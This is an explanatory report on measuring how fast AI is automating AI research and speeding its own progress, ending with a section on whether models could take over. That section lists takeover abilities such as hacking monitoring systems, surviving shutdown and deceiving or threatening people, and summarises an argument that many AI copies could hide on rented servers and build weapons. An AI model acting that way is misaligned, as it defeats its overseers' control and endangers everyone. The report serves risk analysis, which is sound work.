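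Anthropic measures something similar by having a copy of Claude judge whether Claude Code finished a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging, and engineers may have changed which tasks they give Claude Code, but a rise that large is hard to attribute to those problems alone.

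In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures: how much of AI research AI performs itself, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first gives the most direct figure for automation, which Chan and colleagues cite in their paper on intelligence explosions: the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

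The 26% figure is too low as an estimate of everything AI does, because it excludes work that AI does under closer supervision. It could be too high if nobody would have paid a person to do much of the newly automated work. How fast it will grow is also unclear. If it gains five points a month, it will pass 50% in January 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new methods often does, it passed 50% around the end of September 2026. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which is right, and the remaining work may be harder to automate than the first 26% was.

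Google has disclosed less. It took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google said it used AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, to degrees that depended on the task. That describes how widely Google uses AI, but it would be true whether AI did 5% of each task or 95%.

### From research intern to automated researcher

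OpenAI's milestones are about whole jobs instead of shares of work. In the fall of 2025, it set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and by its own measurements it met that deadline. In the six phases, the intern's well-defined tasks cover much of building, running and analyzing, while people still do the deciding. Like a human intern, it needs supervision, and people frequently intervene on tasks that take four to eight hours.

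OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision and make repeated improvements possible. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away".

The significance of the second milestone depends on what human supervisors do. If they still choose the projects and judge the results, OpenAI could meet its goal within the transition period. If they only read a weekly summary, AI could probably replace a leading developer's whole research staff, which would be evidence that the imminent period has begun.

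### Why the last steps matter most

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

In the illustrative 100 hours, building, running and analyzing take 70 hours. If AI does them ten times as fast, they take 7 hours, but the other 30 hours of work remain. The whole job then takes 37 hours, so it is done 2.7 times as fast. The table gives the results for other combinations.

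| Phases that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if those phases go 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if they go 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Build, run and analyze | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| All except decide | 6.9 | 17 |
| All six | 10 | 100 |

In the first row, making AI ten times faster at coding barely speeds up research, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. In the last column, automating the last 5 of 100 hours raises the speedup from 17 to 100. Someone tracking the share of work that AI does would see it rise only from 95% to 100%, and might think little had changed.

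Chan and colleagues warn that most metrics could show heavy automation while progress barely accelerates, because one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, limits the overall pace. When AI takes over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically with only a small change in the metrics.

Both companies expect people's work to shift toward the steps that are not yet automated. OpenAI writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If the automated reviewer takes over most of that review, some other step will become the bottleneck.

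The law assumes that research needs every step in fixed proportions, which may be too strict. A team with cheap agents could rely less on judgement by testing 20 ideas and keeping whichever works, instead of picking one promising idea to test. Human decisions would then hold research back less than in the table. But 20 experiments need more chips than one, and faster coding doesn't shorten the time that experiments take to run. The table leaves that time out, so the real gains could also be smaller.

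Data on who makes decisions are therefore the most useful for telling the transition period from the imminent one. OpenAI's finding that agents write very little high-level planning is some evidence that people still make the decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because deciding takes few words. An agent might write 40 pages of analysis that leave only one sensible choice, and a researcher might then make that choice in a sentence.

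A survey could better measure how much AI guides research decisions. Whenever a company launches a large training run or moves computing power between teams, it could ask the people responsible whether AI proposed the options and whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. But if staff at a leading developer said they usually accepted AI's advice on which research to pursue, that would be stronger evidence of a new phase than a further ten-point rise in the percentage of code written by AI.

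### Who can see the data

Outsiders have no general right to these numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can do this without revealing how much of its research is automated. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, which doesn't show how much a company spends on running its own agents.

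In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues consider these rules together with New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies have to report.

The public therefore relies mostly on what companies volunteer, and companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their automation. High automation impresses investors and recruits, but it may also attract regulators, and companies fear that disclosing details would help their rivals. How a company divides its computing power is among the most sensitive facts on the list of 14. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even how much they used for pre-training. Detailed accounts from outside the companies are unusual.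 In the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) described an October report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as a "rare look".

The closest outside inspection so far took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

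Readers of the result have much less evidence than METR did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR had secured the right to say when redactions mattered, so readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind.

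The public and private versions of a company's report can support different conclusions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, while the private one added that it plausibly had. Someone whose threshold was a doubling of research speed would have concluded a clear "no" from the public version and a "maybe" from the private one.

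Several proposals would narrow this gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The paper on intelligence explosions suggests placing outside auditors or supervisors within companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

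Until such arrangements exist, outsiders can estimate two of the metrics. LinkedIn and similar sites show roughly how many researchers a company employs and who it is hiring, and analysts can use the company's spending to estimate how it divides its computing power. Neither estimate would show whether an AI had begun to choose which research to do.

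## Estimate whether AI is speeding up its own development

Even when AI does most of the hands-on work at a company, the company's models may not improve much faster. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Uplift is one person's gain from using AI. Total research labor depends on uplift, the number of people, and any AI that works without them. The pace of AI progress is how fast the models get better.

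Suppose AI lets each of a company's 1,000 researchers get twice as much done, and the company hires another 500 who are equally productive with AI. The company now has as much research labor as 3,000 people without AI, three times what it started with. Its models will probably improve less than three times as fast, since the researchers share a limited supply of chips and some will duplicate each other's work.

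### How much more researchers produce

Anthropic polled its staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, about how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them. It got 130 answers, and Kwa gives the median, from March 2026, as 4. But people can mean very different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Greenblatt, distinguishes several meanings, including these:

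- Without AI, the company would need its staff to work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- Without AI, it would need four times as many staff.
- Without AI, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long.

Making everyone four times faster is worth much more than hiring four times as many people, who would have to coordinate. How long last week's tasks would have taken without AI is a poor guide to either, because people use AI for extra tasks that are worth less. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was worth as much as making everyone about 1.55 times faster. If he believed the figure was 4, his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff would move from four years away to about 1.3.

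METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. On a question worded the same way for each date, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

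Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's study of early 2025, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the new survey claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about these errors, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR (2026) also criticized one of Anthropic's surveys, from earlier in the year, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

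Code output provides an estimate that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before, and treated research as a combination of code and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

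The estimated uplift barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. If they are hard to substitute, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. The time freed for other work still gives an uplift of 2.75. If they are easy to substitute, researchers would now spend nearly all their time coding, AI would have made coding only about four times faster, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

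The estimate depends more on how much the extra code is worth. Kwa adjusts for AI helping less with important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, as an earlier METR experiment loosely suggests, the uplift falls to about 2. He settled on roughly 2.5 for coding agents alone, and AI's help with other work would raise that figure. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is lower, and the 4 from Anthropic's poll is higher. For mid-2026, a figure between 2 and 3 seems easiest to defend.

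### How much uplift would double the pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. People who agree on the size of the uplift still disagree widely about how much uplift a doubling would require. Kwa estimates about 3.5x and Greenblatt about 5x. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which implies about 40x.

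Redwood Research publishes its formula, so most of this disagreement can be traced. Greenblatt assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on both labor and the computing power available for experiments:

algorithmic pace = uplift^a × experiment computing^(1 − a)

All the quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI, and a is the weight on labor, which he puts at 0.55. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 4 makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt then assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest:

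overall pace = 2/3 × algorithmic pace + 1/3

That makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. For it to be twice as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. Kwa uses the same weight but leaves out larger training runs and asks only when research and development doubles in speed, which requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5.

The same formula can produce the other two figures if labor has a lower weight. Of the weights in this table, Greenblatt considers 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3 plausible to varying degrees. The weights 0.44 and 0.25 are calculated backward from the answers of 8 and 40.

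| Weight on labor | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.44 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 39 |

Anthropic's answer would follow if computing power mattered three times as much as labor. It could also follow if staff overstate AI's value in the survey. If they say "4" when AI is really worth much less, they might say "40" by the time progress doubles. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

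The estimate also depends on how progress divides between algorithms and training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If algorithms account for nine-tenths of progress instead of two-thirds, an uplift of 3.9 is enough to double the overall pace, even with Greenblatt's weight on labor. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to give labor less weight. That would raise the uplift needed.

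The same formula suggests that uplift would have to reach about 34 for overall progress to go five times as fast, which is OpenAI's threshold. An uplift of 34 is slightly beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts his formula. Few people could do 34 times as much while still directing the work, so a sustained fivefold pace would suggest that AI had largely replaced researchers.

### Whether the loop would keep speeding up

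Once AI can do research without people, a company's research labor depends mainly on how many copies of the AI it can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that might take a person a working day. If an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

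A workforce of that size would speed up research at first. For the acceleration to continue, the workforce has to grow faster than new improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation to find out when it would. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor. The rate at which software improves is:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

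The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as software gets better. (It has nothing to do with Kwa's β.)

Under full automation, better software means more researchers. If a company makes its models twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

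(dA/dt) / A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ / β is the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

For a worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39. Every time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, the doublings would take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is:

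4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result depends heavily on r. The last two rows of this table use illustrative values and the same 4.5-month start.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
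| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 115% | 6.3 years | Less than a third of the starting pace |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The estimates could also be wrong in ways the intervals don't cover. They come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so they may credit researchers with some progress that came from more chips, which would make r too high. They also leave out most improvements after pre-training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting people who had published papers, and that count depends on how the field's boundaries are drawn. The model has also only described technologies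 that improved by a few percent a year. If the 76% pattern in the example continued forever, AI would become infinitely good in under 19 months, so something must stop the pattern before then.

Economists call the stronger condition self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham and colleagues define it as the condition in which AI can keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. A company that works twice as fast with AI's help doesn't meet this standard if it still needs new chips to accelerate further. Chan and colleagues think that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

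### What could slow the loop

The growth model leaves out everything except labor and the difficulty of finding improvements. Chan and colleagues consider several other obstacles.

**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers test ideas by training models, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found, on limited data, that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also let companies do bigger training runs, and the experiments then have to grow to match. But researchers can already predict a good deal from very small models, and if better prediction methods let them keep experiments small, the obstacle largely disappears. Whether experiments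 have to grow with training runs is an open question, and it is the same disagreement as the one about the weight on labor in the table above.

**Data.** Text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. This could matter a lot, because better data has improved pre-training more than better model designs have. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with combinations of data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were tiny compared with a frontier training run, so the ratio could differ at that scale.

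Some of the gain from data came from collecting more text, and some came from choosing and filtering it. AI probably can speed up the choosing and filtering, but it can't speed up the collecting much. Models can also learn from their own attempts when a program can check the answers. This is possible for some AI research, because an agent can change training code and see whether the result improves. It is much less possible in biology, where many experiments take place in a laboratory.

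Even a small amount of work that AI can't do can hold back everything else, as Amdahl's law shows. Tom Davidson and colleagues found mathematically that an explosion is still possible in principle if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will still need humans or how much those tasks would slow things down.

**Long training runs.** A frontier training run can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers a company has. In the worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months. Once progress is ten times as fast, software quality would double more than six times during a single run, and the model would be badly out of date before its training finished. Companies would have to improve existing models through post-training or shorten the runs with more efficient methods. Chan and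 colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Toby Ord on how the time between rounds of research affects such an explosion, but they know of no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is somewhat weak evidence about a full intelligence explosion, because a limit on chips or training time that would cap progress at ten times its old pace might be hard to notice at twice the old pace.

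### Whether progress has already sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after individual tests saturate. Anthropic keeps its own version, on which its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend in April 2026. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, and Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored close to the earlier trend.

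By autumn there was more data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or those models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

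Part of this may be a single jump. In a series of forum comments, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so some of the jump could come from size. But METR's evidence counts against a jump followed by growth at the old rate.

The index has sped up before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length before answering. A method that people invented can therefore speed up the index about as much as the change at Anthropic did. It can also speed up some metrics and not others. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four metrics and found none in the one built from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five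 attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks, while Epoch's public index depends more on mathematics at the high end. Anthropic's index is probably the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research, but a company can raise its score on that index by concentrating on coding.

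It is unclear how much of the recent acceleration AI caused. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR thought in October that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In Greenblatt's formula, this requires an uplift of just under 4. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, the figure for all developers, the same calculation gives an uplift of about 2.

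Those results are consistent with Kwa's 2.5, although they come from entirely different data. They also make Anthropic's figure of 40 for a doubling hard to believe, unless its staff have become far more productive than anyone has reported. An uplift of 2 to 4 is less than the fivefold gain that would clearly favor the transition period on this kind of evidence, but it is much more than the "somewhat more productive" expected in the pre-transformative period.

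It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the company's private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above 2.

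### Perplexity as a yardstick

Benchmarks change as models outgrow them, so OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that stays the same. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, before any post-training. If p1 to pN are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

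loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss

On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A newer model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the model at 0.76 among 2.1.

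In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, a model's loss would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to that range, compared with about three years at the old rate.

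The ratio of seven is misleading, however, because the old rate was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a simple explanation for the change in rate, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had already lowered the loss by 0.08, when AI could contribute little to research. At the new rate, the same drop takes about six months.

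Some of the break might also come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord worried about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December 2026, along with several objections to using loss as the basis for limits on AI. Each company tests on its own code, so their losses aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, so it can miss large differences in capability. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point difference is about a year of progress at Anthropic's pace before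 Mythos.

Models that anyone can download show the same thing over a longer period. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. The scores of newer models on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models are similar, pre-training explains only about half of their progress.

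The reverse also seems to happen. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability indices show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model could get better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long reasoning. Loss is therefore most useful for comparing one company's models over time, together with an index of what the finished models can do.

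### Telling acceleration from noise and added computing power

In the growth model, an explosion would show up as doubling times that keep getting shorter. One short doubling is weak evidence of this because measurement error could produce it. Suppose researchers typically misjudge a model's level by half a doubling. The difference between two models is then uncertain by about 0.7 doublings. If the true doubling time is 4.5 months, two models released 4.5 months apart could easily seem to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 doublings apart, so the estimated doubling time could range from 2.6 to 15 months.

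With a longer record, we can tell the possibilities apart. In the worked example, software quality doubles six times in 15 months, while steady progress would give only 3.4 doublings. That difference is nearly four times the typical error, so chance would rarely produce it.

The shape of the curve also matters, because a leap, a faster steady pace and a continuing acceleration can look alike at first. This table shows how many points a company's best model would gain in each case on an index that used to rise by 15.5 points a year.

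| What happened | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 16 | 31 | 47 |
| One leap of 6 points, then the old pace | 22 | 37 | 53 |
| The pace rose once, to 1.9 times the old one | 29 | 59 | 88 |
| The pace rises continuously, doubling every year | 22 | 67 | 157 |

After one year, the leap and the continuous acceleration differ by less than a point. Epoch's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about seven points wide, so nobody could tell the two apart. After two years, they differ by 30 points. Cotra's article gives a "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year, which assumes the acceleration compounds, as in the last row. But a single rise in pace fits Anthropic's data since October 2025 about equally well. Anyone testing this should also fix the date of the supposed break before looking at the next models,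 because choosing it afterward moved Anthropic's estimate from 1.86 to 4.28.

More computing power can also bend a curve, but only if it grows faster than it used to, because the old trend already included steady growth. Suppose training runs used to triple in size every year and provided a third of the 15.5 points, or about 5. To double the overall pace if algorithms improved no faster than before, larger training runs would have to provide about 21 points a year. That takes four triplings, so training runs would have to grow 81-fold in a year. A company could check this by comparing models that it trained with the same amount of computing power. If the newer ones are improving faster than before, larger training runs can't be the explanation.

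Computing power for experiments is harder to rule out, since it speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. With Greenblatt's weights, tripling it every year multiplies the algorithmic pace by about 1.6 a year, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. In Kwa's example, if experiment computing grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go five times as fast, but AI itself would contribute only a doubling. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company gives its researchers, which companies rarely disclose.

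The timing of faster progress can also help show whether AI caused it. If it did, progress should speed up some months after a strong model's internal release, because staff must first start using the model and the results appear in models trained later. The speedup should also be greatest on the teams that use the model most. If the cause was instead a backlog of human ideas, progress would speed up briefly, then slow as the company used them up.

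The clearest test would come if a company stopped adding chips and researchers. If its doubling times kept shrinking across several models, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just to run this test, but a shortage of chips or electricity could create nearly the same conditions.

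## Judge whether models could take over if they tried

Faster progress brings takeover-capable AI closer, but the pace of progress doesn't show how close such AI is now. Judging that requires assessing what models could do against people trying to stop them. Nobody can test this directly, because a complete test would require a takeover.

### What would count as a takeover

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone. Laws and official reports usually refer to "loss of control" instead, but define it differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the definitions. Some writers apply the term only to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus, a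 statement of research priorities, counts only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes losses that people could reverse. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition. On one reading, it covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which an ordinary software bug could cause.

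Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. If AI permanently ruled over living people, that would be a takeover by Karnofsky's definition, but it has no clear place on this scale because the study left out human disempowerment.

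These definitions all describe events, whereas "takeover-capable" describes an ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* helps separate the two by distinguishing means (the harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). A takeover-capable model has the means and the opportunity, whatever its motives. A model could therefore become takeover-capable without any further training, for example if armies let it run their drones or its developer stopped monitoring it.

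### The abilities a takeover would need

The means consist of several abilities, which don't have to develop together:

- **Long-range planning:** keeping a plan going for months, including waiting while the AI is still weak.
- **Cyber offense:** breaking into computer systems, including the ones people use to monitor the AI.
- **Gaining resources:** getting money, passwords and computing power.
- **Surviving without human help:** continuing to run after the developer tries to shut it down and, eventually, keeping power and chips supplied.
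- **Persuasion:** recruiting, deceiving or threatening people.
- **Coordination among copies:** dividing up work and keeping to a shared plan that no person arranged.
- **Action in the physical world:** using robots, weapons or people who do what the AI asks.

An AI might not need all of them, since one that could persuade enough people might not need robots.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people would be enough for a takeover if there were very many of them. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. Many takeover stories instead involve a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody can resist.

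The argument's first premise is that a developer could run several hundred million copies of a model on the computers it used for training. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, so their number might reach billions.

Models trying to take over would be easy to stop while people could shut down a few data centers, so they would need somewhere safe to run. They might use money, lies or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or pretend to do their normal work on the AI company's own machines. Once they had a safe base, they could build up weapons and allies until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

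More recent estimates of the starting population are smaller. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers. That is at most a tenth of Karnofsky's figure and less than 1% of the world's working-age population, but still about ten times the size of the US armed forces. With 20 million copies, the argument depends more on how quickly they could get additional computing power.

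Karnofsky also assumes from the start that the copies would work together against people, so the argument itself is no evidence that they would.

### Physical limits, human defenses and rival AIs

AI runs on chips, and chips depend on power stations, spare parts and long supply chains that people operate. Chan and colleagues note that even AI that outperformed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and special materials need new supply chains. This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI quickly builds its own industry, but it is less convincing if AI takes control of the industry that people already run.

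An AI might not need to control most of the world's weapons either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups of people seizing power with AI's help, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. But human plotters also need soldiers and officials to go along with the new government, and people may be much less willing to obey an AI.

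Defenders would have AI too. In cybersecurity, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI. Biology favors the attacker more, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Defenders also learn from early attacks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of banks that respond to the first AI-assisted frauds by investing in better detection. This works for threats that start small, but a takeover might start suddenly, like a revolution in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

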